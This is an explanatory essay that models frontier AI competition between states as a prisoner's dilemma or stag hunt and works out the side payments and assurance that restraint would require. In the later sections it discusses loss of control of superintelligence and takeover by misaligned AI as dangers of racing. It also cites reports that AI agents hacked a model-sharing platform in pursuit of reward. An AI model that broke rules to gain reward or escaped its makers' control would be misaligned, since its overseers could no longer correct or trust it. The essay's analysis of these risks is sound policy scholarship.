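# Frontier AI development as a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, and the compensation each implies

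## The two games and why they call for different offers

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are two of the simplest models in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Scholars of international relations have used both for decades to think about arms races, and both now appear in arguments over frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at any given time. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would rather hold back together than race together. In a stag hunt, each side likes mutual restraint best but prefers to race if the other is racing.

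Suppose one government asks another for restraint, which here means slowing, pausing or giving up frontier AI development. What it must offer depends on which game the other state is in. A state in a prisoner's dilemma will want a side payment, which could be money, technology, access or another benefit that makes up for what it forgoes. A state in a stag hunt already wants the deal but worries about whether its rival will hold back. It mainly needs assurance, which is anything that makes it more confident of the rival's restraint, such as verification. An offer designed for the wrong game could waste a great deal of money, or fail.

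### One table, five games

Two states each choose between restraint and racing. The first letter in each cell is the payoff to the state whose choices label the rows.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | R, R | S, T |
| **State races** | T, S | P, P |

A state receives R (the reward) if both states hold back, T (the temptation) if it races while the other holds back, P (the punishment) if both race, and S (the sucker's payoff) if it holds back alone. The two games differ only in how the states rank these four payoffs.

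The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story that Oye retells in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985). Police hold two suspects but can prove only a minor charge. If both stay silent, both get a light sentence (R). If one informs, the informer goes free (T) and the silent partner gets a very heavy sentence (S). If both inform, both get a moderate sentence (P). Each suspect ranks the outcomes T > R > P > S. Informing is better whatever the partner does, so both inform, and both do worse than if they had stayed silent.

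In the stag hunt, hunters surround a stag. If all stay at their posts, they catch it and eat well (R). If one leaves to chase a passing rabbit, that hunter eats lightly (T), but the stag escapes and the others get nothing (S). If all chase rabbits, each has some chance of a light meal (P). The ranking is R > T ≥ P > S. Swapping T and R is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma ranking into a stag hunt ranking.

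Three more rankings fit the same table. In chicken (T > R > S > P), mutual racing is the worst outcome, so a state that is sure its rival will race does better to hold back. In harmony, restraint is best whatever the rival does (R > T and S > P). Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, distinguishes harmony from cooperation because in harmony nobody has to adjust anything. In deadlock, the players prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint (P > R), so an agreement that only commits them to restraint gives them nothing they want.

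### What confidence can and cannot do

An everyday example shows how the ranking affects a choice. Two shops face each other across a street, and each owner must decide, once and without consulting the other, whether to open on Sundays. A shop that opens alone takes customers from its neighbour. If both open, they share the same customers and each pays an extra day's wages. The middle column below gives one owner's weekly profit in pounds. The last column gives that profit if a street market offers each shop £150 a week for the space outside, but only if both are shut.

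| Own choice and neighbour's choice | Without the market | With the market |
|---|---|---|
| Open, neighbour shut (T) | 400 | 400 |
| Shut, neighbour shut (R) | 300 | 450 |
| Open, neighbour open (P) | 200 | 200 |
| Shut, neighbour open (S) | 100 | 100 |

Without the market, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each owner earns £100 more by opening than by shutting, whether the neighbour opens or shuts. Opening is therefore a dominant strategy, a choice that is better whatever the other player does. When both owners open, they reach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. This is the only equilibrium here, and each owner earns £100 less than if both had stayed shut.

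With the market, the same street becomes a stag hunt, and neither owner has a dominant strategy any longer. Both shutting is an equilibrium, since an owner who opened alone would drop from £450 to £400. Both opening is still an equilibrium too, since an owner who shut alone would drop from £200 to £100. The better choice now depends on what the owner expects the neighbour to do. The usual way to compare the choices is by expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. An owner who thinks the neighbour equally likely to open or shut expects £275 from shutting and £300 from opening. At 80% confidence that the neighbour will shut, the figures are £380 and £360. Shutting has the higher expected value when that confidence is above two-thirds.

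In general, let q be a state's confidence, the probability it gives to its rival's holding back. Restraint then beats racing by

q(R − T) + (1 − q)(S − P).

In a prisoner's dilemma both brackets are negative, so no value of q makes the total positive. Even certainty that the rival will hold back does not help, because a restrained rival is exactly the one worth racing against. In a stag hunt the first bracket is positive and the second negative, and restraint wins once

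q > (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)].

Oye held that in games played only once, the likelihood of cooperation depends, in theory, on the order of the payoffs and not on their sizes. This is right for the prisoner's dilemma, but it holds for a stag hunt only if each player is sure what the other will do. Suppose that a shop that shut alone lost its regular customers for good, so that S fell from £100 to a loss of £750. The ranking of the payoffs would be the same, but the owner would now need to be 95% confident that the other shop would shut too before staying shut.

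### How the games came to stand for relations between states

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked for the Air Force and whose analysts have since modelled the AI race. The mathematician Albert Tucker soon added the story about prisoners and named the game. According to the political theorist Amadae, Thomas Schelling later used it to model the nuclear standoff while defending mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither superpower will attack if the other can destroy it in reply.

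The stag hunt is two centuries older than the prisoner's dilemma. Jean-Jacques Rousseau told it in his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). Although everybody in the story wants the same thing, Kenneth Waltz used it to show why states fail to realise common interests under anarchy, that is, with no world government to enforce promises.

Robert Jervis compared the two games in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He began by observing that the stag hunters can fail to reach the outcome that is every hunter's first choice. One hunter may not understand the situation, may lack self-control when a rabbit runs by, or may fear that another hunter is unreliable. If he voices that fear, the others have more reason to expect him to leave. A hunter who will starve if he misses a meal may take the rabbit even if he trusts his companions, which corresponds to the very low S in the shop example.

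He argues that cooperation is harder for states than for the hunters. A government that wants to preserve the present order cannot commit its successors to preserving it. States may seek control of land or resources abroad to protect what they already have. Many steps a state takes to make itself safer also make others less safe, which is the security dilemma of his title.

Jervis then listed three ways to make mutual cooperation more likely: increasing the payoff from cooperating (by raising R or S), reducing the payoff from defecting (by lowering T or P), and raising each side's expectation that the other will cooperate. A side payment increases the payoff from cooperating, and Jervis saw that it could serve the payer too, because even a benefit that goes entirely to the other state makes that state more likely to cooperate. He added that the benefit must not leave the recipient better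 able to threaten the payer later, a condition that matters if the payment is technology. Inspection can raise each side's expectation that the other will cooperate, and he recommended it for cases where each is ready to cooperate if it expects the other to.

### Collaboration, coordination and assurance

In the 1980s Arthur Stein and Duncan Snidal asked what kind of agreement each sort of problem needs. Stein's *Coordination and Collaboration* (1982) distinguishes two kinds of problem. In the first, as in the prisoner's dilemma, independent choices lead to an outcome that everyone likes less than another available one, so states must collaborate. Their agreement has to define cheating and include ways to detect it and secure compliance, because each party would still gain by breaking the agreement. In the second, states mainly want to avoid a clash and more than one arrangement would do,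 so they need only coordinate, as drivers do by keeping to the right. Once the convention exists it enforces itself, because a driver who breaks it alone is the first to suffer.

Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, likewise objected to the habit of treating the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of cooperation. He argued that the institutions suited to prisoner's dilemmas differ in formality, stability and adaptability from those suited to coordination problems. He meant the coordination model to supplement the prisoner's dilemma model, not replace it.

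*Why Nations Cooperate* (Stein 1990), which reprints the 1982 article with slight changes, treats the stag hunt as an "assurance game", separate from coordination problems, though both have more than one equilibrium. In coordination problems, the players may not care which equilibrium they reach, or may disagree about it, whereas the hunters all prefer the same one. Stein thinks the assurance game is fairly easy to resolve, because players who know each other's preferences will converge on the outcome they both like best. His example is extradition. Some states hand over fugitives on an informal understanding that others will do the same. Other states want a treaty first, but the treaty only assures them that their partners will reciprocate.

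Stein and Jervis describe the same ranking of outcomes but disagree about how much trouble it causes. Much of the disagreement comes from the stakes and from what the players know. A state that hands over a fugitive and gets none back has lost little, so its S is not far below its P, and it needs only modest confidence that the other side will cooperate. Stein also assumes that the players' preferences are known, but a government may suspect that its rival secretly prefers T to R. When a state fears for its survival, Jervis's version looks like the safer guide. Assurance may then have to include much of the monitoring that Stein reserved for collaboration, even though neither side wants to cheat.

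### Changed payoffs or changed expectations

Getting players to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma requires changing the payoffs, while in a stag hunt it is enough to assure each player that the other will cooperate. In the shop example without the market, reassurance won't persuade a profit-minded owner to shut on Sunday. A landlord could persuade the owner by paying £120 a week to any shop that shut, because shutting would then be better whatever the neighbour did. With the market, the owners need no further money if each is sure the other will shut.

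This rule is too simple, though, because the terms of a payment matter as well as its size. The market's rent is also a payment, but the owners get it only if both shops are shut. It therefore turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each owner still has to trust the other to shut. The landlord's £120 would have removed that problem.

A payment can also provide assurance. Jervis discussed a proposal to guarantee white residents of Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe) a fair price for their property if they left. He expected it to make them more likely to stay, because nobody would need to rush to leave before the others. He called their situation a prisoner's dilemma, but people who are willing to stay if most others stay rank the outcomes as the hunters do, which is why the guarantee could work. In the shop example with the market, promising £100 to an owner who shuts and finds the neighbour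 open raises S to the level of P. Shutting is then at least as good as opening, however confident the owner is that the neighbour will shut, and if both owners respond by shutting, the promise costs nothing. Without the market, the same promise would fail because an owner would still make £100 more by opening while the neighbour was shut.

Jervis argued that one can analyse a prisoner's dilemma much like a stag hunt if the players expect to meet again indefinitely. Defection is then no longer the only rational choice, because cheating today may lose the cheater the other side's cooperation tomorrow. Stein doubted that this helps states very often. States can disappear, so they cannot treat the game as endless, and the stakes are usually so high that fear of exploitation prevents cooperation unless there is an agreement.

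Others have questioned whether analysis should start by sorting cases into these two games. Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argued that both games are usually inadequate models of the conflicts that scholars use them to explain. Following Wagner, Oye advised suspecting deadlock first when states are in conflict, before asking why they failed to realize a common interest. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, replied to Stein and Snidal that the problems they described come in sequence, with states first bargaining over which deal to make and then facing the problem of enforcing it. On that view, a state in a stag hunt may still haggle over terms. Jervis had already made a similar observation, that a state which believes its partner badly needs an agreement can threaten to walk away unless it gets more.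 This gives a government that would hold back without compensation a reason to act as if it needed compensation.

Anyone designing an offer therefore has to work out the other side's payoffs rather than simply take its word for them, and governments do not always write down even their own in full. Jervis reprints a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared three cases. If only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and the money would be gone. He concluded that Britain should build, but he never considered the case in which neither did, an omission that Jervis thought had strongly biased the analysis. In the terms of the table, the memorandum gives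 T, S and P but not R. R was higher than P, because two railways that cancel out are worse than none by the cost of building. But R was higher than T only if the defensive advantage was worth less than the railway cost, so the memorandum cannot show whether Britain was in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

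## Writing down the payoffs and finding the game

The British memorandum on the Seistan railway left out one of the four cells. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) fills in all four for a race between two countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. The model is about as simple as it could be while still allowing for both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. It takes four numbers, and a single comparison between them determines which game the countries are playing.

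### Filling in the four cells

Each country chooses between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one, which gains speed by moving resources away from reducing risks. The two countries choose once, at the same time, without knowing each other's choice. Exactly one of them then develops AGI first, whatever they choose, so restraint in this model means developing AGI more slowly and carefully, not giving it up.

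The country that develops AGI first receives A, the expected value of developing and using it. The other receives B, the value of adopting AGI that its rival has developed. If both go at the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a chance x of being first, where x is more than zero but less than one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c. Abraham and colleagues intend c to cover the misuse of AGI to make new weapons, AGI that nobody controls, and instability between great powers.

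In the notation of the earlier table, one state's expected payoffs are these.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | R = 0.5A + 0.5B | S = xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **State races** | T = (1 − x)A + xB − c | P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Abraham and colleagues give no values for the four numbers. For illustration, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.3. If both states hold back, each expects the average of A and B, which is 60. If both race, each expects 60 − c. A state that races alone has a 70% chance of 100 and a 30% chance of 20, so it expects 76 − c. A state that holds back alone has those chances reversed, so it expects 44 − c.

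### The test for which game it is

Suppose first that the rival holds back. By racing, the state changes its payoff by

T − R = (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c.

If the rival races, the state gains by racing too:

P − S = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

Both lines contain the product (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is the racing gain, g. A − B is how much better it is to be first than second, and 0.5 − x is how much racing raises a state's chance of being first. In the example, racing raises that chance by 20 percentage points whether the rival holds back (from 50% to 70%) or races (from 30% to 50%). A − B is 80, so g is 0.2 × 80 = 16.

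The two lines differ only by c, because a state that races creates the danger only if its rival is holding back. If the rival is already racing, the state cannot remove the danger by holding back.

If g is greater than c, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. If g is less than c, the ranking is R > T > P > S and they are in a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. With the example's values of A, B and x, one value of c gives the prisoner's dilemma and another gives the stag hunt.

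| Shared loss | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 10 | 66 | 60 | 50 | 34 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| c = 40 | 36 | 60 | 20 | 4 | Stag hunt |

The other three games cannot arise if c is positive, being first is better than being second, and the faster state is more likely to win. Deadlock and chicken would both require a negative c, meaning that careless development benefited the world. Harmony would require a negative g, which could happen if the second country to get AGI did better than the first.

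Abraham and colleagues describe the test as whether the benefits of being first outweigh the risks. For a stag hunt, c has to exceed g, the expected gain from racing, rather than the whole gap between A and B. In the stag hunt above, the gap is 80 and c is only 40, but racing gains a state just a fifth of the gap in expectation, or 16. The value of x therefore matters as much as the size of the prize. If a careful state would still be first 45% of the time, g would drop to 4, and a shared loss of 10 would be enough for a stag hunt.

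### The price of restraint

Abraham and colleagues do not calculate a side payment, but their payoffs imply one. A state with confidence q that its rival will hold back expects to gain g − c from racing with probability q, and g with probability 1 − q. Altogether it expects to gain

q(g − c) + (1 − q)g = g − q·c.

A side payment has to make up for this, and if the result is negative there is nothing to make up for. The price of restraint is therefore

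t = max(0, g − q·c).

At a payment of exactly t the state is indifferent, so in practice the offer has to be a little higher.

| Confidence q | Price if c = 10 | Price if c = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 13.5 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 |

Payment and confidence can replace each other because both offset g. A state that holds back gives up g for certain but escapes c only if the rival holds back too, so its restraint is worth q·c to it before any payment. Each extra 10 percentage points of confidence lower the price by a tenth of c. With c at 10, inspections that raised a state's confidence from 10% to 40% would save the payer 3. With c at 40, the same inspections would save 12 and bring the price down to zero.

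In a stag hunt, the price reaches zero once q is at least g/c, here 16/40 or 0.4. (The general formula for the confidence a stag hunt needs gives the same answer.) In a prisoner's dilemma, g/c is greater than one, so confidence alone can't bring the price to zero. Even a state certain of its rival's restraint would gain 16 by racing and lose only 10 from the danger, so somebody has to pay it the other 6, or g − c. Assurance still lowers the price, which would be 16 without it.

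The formula applies to a payment that the state receives whenever it holds back, whatever the rival does. If the state is paid only when both hold back, a promise is worth q times its amount to the state, so the payer has to promise t/q. With c at 10 and q at 1/2, the payer has to promise 22 instead of 11.

At the other extreme, a state that is sure its rival will race has a price of 16 in both columns, and c makes no difference. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models this case. Two states decide when to deploy AGI, and the first to deploy takes nearly everything. If its AGI does not share human aims, both states are ruined. A state suffers the same ruin whether it leads or follows, so a bigger catastrophe does not delay deployment. It only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", in which states deploy although they expect to lose by it.

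Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, find that a large enough c makes restraint stable. Tan attributes the difference to timing. They model the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan's model assumes that the race is under way and that the rival will accelerate by default. In terms of the formula, Tan sets q to zero. The disagreement is then less about how bad a catastrophe would be than about whether anything could still persuade one state that the other will stop. If something could, c would again affect whether restraint is stable.

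### Slowing down or giving up

So far, holding back has only meant slowing down, which left a state with a 30% chance of being first against a racing rival and an even chance if both held back. A state that gives up frontier development altogether has no chance of being first, so its x is zero. If its rival gives up as well, nobody has AGI and both states live with the status quo.

The RAND model has no payoff for a world without AGI, so we need a fifth number. Suppose this outcome is worth 60 to each state, the same as careful development by both. A state that races alone is now sure to be first and gets 100 − c, while a state that gives up alone gets 20 − c. If both race, each still gets 60 − c. The racing gain is 40 against either kind of rival, up from 16, and the required compensation rises with it.

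| Shared loss and confidence | Price of slowing down | Price of giving up |
|---|---|---|
| c = 10, q = 0 | 16 | 40 |
| c = 10, q = 1 | 6 | 30 |
| c = 40, q = 0.4 | 0 | 24 |
| c = 40, q = 1 | 0 | 0 |

A danger large enough to make a state slow down without compensation may therefore not be enough to make it give up development. With c at 40, a state that is 40% confident its rival will cooperate would slow down without compensation but would want 24 to give up development. Even if it were certain of its rival's cooperation, it would be indifferent between continuing and giving up development without compensation. A government that calculates the compensation for a slowdown and then asks a state to give up development will offer far too little.

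Valuing the status quo at 60 is convenient because a state then gains the same amount from racing whether its rival races or renounces AGI. Other values can change the game. If a world without AGI were worth only 30 to each state, then with c at 10 both would prefer mutual racing (50) to mutual renunciation (30), which is a deadlock. If it were worth 80, then with c at 40 they would be in a stag hunt, and each would give up AGI without payment once it was more than two-thirds confident that the other would too. Which game the states are in may depend as much on how they value the status quo as on how much they fear AGI.

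*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, starts from the case where neither side builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and both get zero. A side that builds it alone either wins W or, with probability p, loses control of it and suffers a disaster D along with everyone else. Building alone is worse than mutual restraint if p is greater than W/(W + |D|), where |D| is the size of the disaster. If the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a chance above 10% makes the game a stag hunt, and if it is 99 times as bad, a chance above 1% does.

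How bad it would be to come second does not affect this threshold. When both sides give up there is no winner, so the builder compares victory with the status quo rather than with defeat. In the RAND model, by contrast, B is part of the test, because one country comes second even when both hold back. Fear of losing still determines how confident a state that has renounced AGI must be in its rival, but it cannot turn the post's stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

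The word "moratorium" can obscure which kind of restraint a model covers. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. In their model, a state either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pauses to maximise safety. Maximising safety reduces capability, so a state with a big enough lead can pause and still win. This kind of pause is closer to RAND's baseline than to renunciation, and compensation calculated from the model would not cover a permanent ban.

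*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also allows a pause to end. Two firms can choose any speed from a full stop to a full race at every moment, and a firm that has stopped can start again. A disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. The paper considers two patterns of play, racing and holding to a safe pace. If the risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium. At intermediate risk both are, as in a stag hunt. At high risk only the safe pace is an equilibrium, a result that RAND's payoffs cannot produce. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

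Two details of their model affect how much compensation a state would need. A state that can resume development gives up less than one that renounces it permanently, so it should accept less, though its rival also has more reason to doubt that the pause will last. Capabilities that are already ahead of safety also continue to produce risk during a pause, so a state that stops late may avoid only part of c and would then need more compensation than the formula suggests.

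### Errors that change the answer

Analysts are most likely to go wrong when they put numbers into the table, for example by using the whole value of AI as the racing gain, g. Abraham and colleagues mention estimates that AI could be worth $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide, but g may be only a small fraction of that. Any value a country would also get as second mover cancels out of A − B, and the rest counts only to the extent that racing improves the country's chance of being first.

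An analyst can also easily count a benefit twice. Suppose that being ahead instead of behind is worth 30 to a state's security. An analyst who adds 30 to A for the advantage and subtracts 30 from B for the vulnerability has widened the gap by 60, so g rises by 12 when it should rise by 6. Risk can be counted twice in the same way, if the analyst lowers A for the chance of an accident while racing and then also subtracts c. So can offers of technology, because B already includes what a country gains by adopting its rival's AGI. A promise of access is therefore a payment only if it gives the country more than it would have got anyway.

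The loss c is an expected loss, the size of a catastrophe multiplied by how much racing raises its probability. If racing adds a 15% chance of losing 200, c is 30. Roussel and colleagues use a capital C for the size of the catastrophe itself, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Using their C as c in the RAND test would make the danger look several times larger than it is.

A ranking of the outcomes is enough to identify the game, but not to calculate the price. Textbooks often give the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma as 4, 3, 2 and 1. If those numbers went into the calculation above, the state would gain 1 by racing whatever its rival did, so the price would be 1 at every level of confidence and assurance would appear worthless. In the running example, which has the same ranking, complete confidence lowers the price by 10. An analyst therefore needs to know how large the differences between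 outcomes are, and stating the price in dollars also requires an exchange rate. If one point stood for $10 billion, the prices of 6 and 16 would be $60 billion and $160 billion. The payoffs don't include that rate, and a government that fears for its survival may not have one.

The two states may see different values of c, and assuming otherwise is perhaps the most consequential mistake. Roussel and colleagues point out that states act on the danger they perceive, whatever the real danger is. Suppose one state puts c at 40 and the other puts it at 10. The first is in a stag hunt and the second is in a prisoner's dilemma. The second will race unless someone pays it, and if the first knows this, its q is zero and it will race too, although it would much rather not. An offer of a little over 16 would get the second state to hold back even if it expected its rival to race. Once the first state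 could see that the offer had worked, it would hold back without being paid. Paying both states would waste half the money, and reassuring both without paying either would fail.

States may disagree about the other numbers as well. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles, and that current ways of assessing it are imprecise and often wrong. They expect rivals to reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power. Two governments looking at the same laboratories could then put very different values on x and on A − B.

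A state may also think that its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. Tan shows that the danger then no longer cancels out. The state has an additional reason to deploy first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium", and this reason is stronger the worse the catastrophe would be. Warning such a state about the dangers of AGI might therefore make it race harder.

### What the model leaves out

Abraham and colleagues list many of these simplifications themselves. In their model, AGI is certain to arrive, and both countries have the same payoffs, the same information and the same view of the risks. There are only two countries, although firms and other states are racing too. Each country chooses once, though Abraham and colleagues also present a version with repeated choices. The countries also choose simultaneously, which matters in the running example. If one state could visibly and irrevocably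 hold back first, its rival would hold back too when c is 40, because it would get 60 rather than 36, but would race when c is 10, because it would get 66 rather than 60.

Several of the listed limits concern the racing gain. A country that comes second may benefit from the first country's efforts, perhaps so much that coming second is better. In that case, g is negative and nobody needs to pay for restraint. An accelerating country might also cause minor accidents and then lose its lead to a public backlash. A and B also combine the value of developing AGI with the value of spreading and adopting it. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States may care more about developing frontier models and China more about putting them to wide use. If so, A − B could be smaller for China than a calculation based on American priorities would give.

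Another limit of the model is that the loss, c, is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. It does not depend on how valuable the AGI is either, though a more powerful system could well be more dangerous. Abraham and colleagues also accept that speed might not increase risk.

Another assumption in their payoff tables makes a large difference. Both countries suffer c if either accelerates, even if the careful country develops AGI. This makes sense if the danger comes from the race itself, such as through a war between the two. It makes less sense if the danger is an uncontrolled AGI, since the careful country would presumably build a safer one. Suppose instead that c strikes only when an accelerating country gets there first. A state that holds back against a racing rival then still has a 30% chance of preventing the disaster by winning. With c at 40, the compensation it needs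 at zero confidence falls from 16 to 4. With c above about 53, it would hold back whatever the rival did, and the stag hunt would become a harmony game.

Sabotage is missing too. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but each side does best to sabotage the other. In Root's models, repeated play, destabilising new weapons and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes worsen the rivalry, while risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation. If a state expects sabotage whether or not it holds back, paying it to slow down does not address one of its main worries.

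## Judging whether racing is a losing bet for the state that races

The compensation needed for restraint depends on the shared loss, c, which nobody has measured. Analysts have instead published arguments about how large the danger is relative to the prize. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes one of the boldest claims, that even the winner of a race should expect to end up worse off, because it will probably deploy an unsafe system before establishing control.

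A stag hunt only requires that racing alone be worse than mutual restraint (T < R). In the running example with c at 40, a state that races alone expects 36, but it would have had 60 if both states had held back. Racing is a losing bet in that sense, even though its expected value is above zero.

### Turning the case for racing against itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the premises of people who want the United States to race to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), then argue that those premises make racing a mistake. They use "restraint" to mean giving up any project to build ASI while carrying on with other AI.

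They take two premises from the case for racing. The first is that ASI would give whoever built it a decisive military advantage, which would have to include the ability to defeat nuclear retaliation. The second is that states are rational, understand what ASI could do and care most about their own survival. From these they derive three dangers to the state that races.

One risk of racing is war. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project is finished, and may gamble that the fighting will stay limited. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to avoid this. Its rivals might not grasp what ASI could do, but then there would be no race to win. It might keep the project secret, but the project's energy use, supply chains and researchers would probably reveal it. Or its rivals might expect to win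 themselves, in which case the race is close and nobody has time to spare for safety.

War is the most contested of the three dangers. Rendall and colleagues point out that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and that the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war over research that looks harmless. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again if its rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. War therefore adds most to c late in a race, when the rival can see that superintelligence is near.

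The second danger is losing control of the system. An ASI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would be just as dangerous to its maker if it escaped control. A decisive advantage also implies rapid progress, because the leader's system has to beat other advanced AI systems as well as armies. If capabilities jump that fast, control methods that worked on earlier systems may fail, with little time to devise new ones. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is. They give good reasons to think the risk is higher if ASI confers a decisive advantage, but these reasons don't show that the risk outweighs the gain.

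Other evidence doesn't settle the matter either. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. They also quote a review from the same year by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. As evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, they cite reports that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026. The incident makes a loss of control easier to take seriously, but we can't derive a value for c from it.

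The third danger is concentrated power at home. The company, project leader or security officials in control of an ASI would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens too, which would make a coup far more likely to succeed. Katzke and Futerman think a successful American project would probably undermine the liberal democracy it set out to defend. A democracy would lose by this, but the people who would hold the power may not see it as a loss. A government that has already concentrated power has less to fear from this danger, so it may matter more to Washington than to Beijing.

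### How much the survival premise does

The second premise matters more than it first appears. Suppose survival with independence is worth 1 to a state, and extinction and subjugation are both worth 0. Let d be the chance that racing ends in disaster. A state that races alone and is sure to win expects 1 − d, while mutual restraint gives it 1. Racing alone is a losing bet for any d above 0, because winning gives the state nothing it didn't already have.

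A state that wants dominance for its own sake may reach a different answer. If d is 10%, it will race alone if dominance would add more than a ninth to the value of survival. If d is 50%, it will race alone only if dominance would more than double that value. Katzke and Futerman say that their analysis holds even if states only mildly prefer mutual restraint. That is true for a state that wants only security, but we can conclude much less from it about a state that also wants dominance.

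Even a state that cares only about security may decide to race. In one example, the United States is on the verge of building ASI and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build ASI if it does not, which it considers equally bad. The United States therefore goes ahead, because it is only 80% confident that China will show restraint and would need to be more than 90% confident to hold back. In general, a state that is sure to win the race needs confidence above 1 − d in its rival's restraint to hold back, where d is the risk that its own ASI leads to disaster. A 50% risk would lower the requirement to 50%.

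Katzke and Futerman write that verification could be far from perfect and still make cooperation possible. Whether it could depends on d. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. With these numbers a state would need only 11% confidence in its rival, but on the survival scale a payoff of 2 out of 10 implies an 80% chance of disaster for a state that races alone. (Their table is a stag hunt only if one reads the column player's payoff first. In the usual order it describes harmony.)

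### If the advantage is large but not decisive

Katzke and Futerman accept that AI might improve military power gradually. Other states could then keep up by running their own projects, and knowledge would spread across borders, so the leader would probably never get far enough ahead to dominate. They conclude that states would then have no motive to race for ASI.

But many outcomes lie between parity and domination. A state might gain several years of better cyber weapons, better intelligence and faster growth without being able to disarm a nuclear power. In such cases, both the prize and the dangers are smaller. A rival whose deterrent is safe has less reason to start a war, and a system that cannot overpower an army is less of a threat to its maker. Slower progress also leaves more time to work on control.

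Whether racing is still a losing bet depends on whether g or c shrinks faster. Suppose that g falls from 16 to 8. If c falls from 40 to 20, the states are still in a stag hunt. If c falls to 4, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and even a state certain of its rival's restraint would want a payment of 4 not to race. We cannot determine which case applies from the argument from decisive advantage, and Katzke and Futerman do not claim that we can. They distinguish an ASI race from the pursuit of a general technological lead, and they think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. A government that wants to pay for a slowdown in ordinary frontier models should not assume that their stag hunt model applies.

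### Smaller prizes and provoked rivals

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from the prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to advocates of racing and revise its payoffs one step at a time. They intend only the order of the payoffs to matter. They count a state as racing if its main aim is to speed up its AI development and reach AGI first, so restraint can mean slower, more careful development or an agreement not to build AGI.

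| Step | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Add the dangers of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Doubt the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Borderline |
| Add cooperation and deterrence | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

Neither the second row nor the third is a stag hunt. In the third row, racing alone is only as good as mutual restraint, but racing is still never the worse choice. The game changes in the last step, which raises R from 3 to 5 on the grounds that cooperation and deterrence would limit the risks. A sceptic could object that this counts the benefits of an agreement before anyone has shown that the states can reach one.

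Their argument is stronger than their tables suggest. They subtract the dangers only from the payoff for mutual racing, although several of them, such as loss of control, would also threaten a state that raced alone. Taking one point off T as well would leave it at 2 after the third step, and the payoffs would then already rank as in a stag hunt, without a bonus for cooperation.

The dangers they consider are takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of AI that does obey its owners, preventive war, a cascade of social breakdowns and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. Technical work on alignment (making AI act as its developers intend) would remove only the first. Several small risks can also add up. Five independent risks of 5% each give a 23% chance of at least one disaster. But c includes only the risk that racing adds. If each risk would be 3% under careful development, the total would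 be 14%, and racing would add about 9 points.

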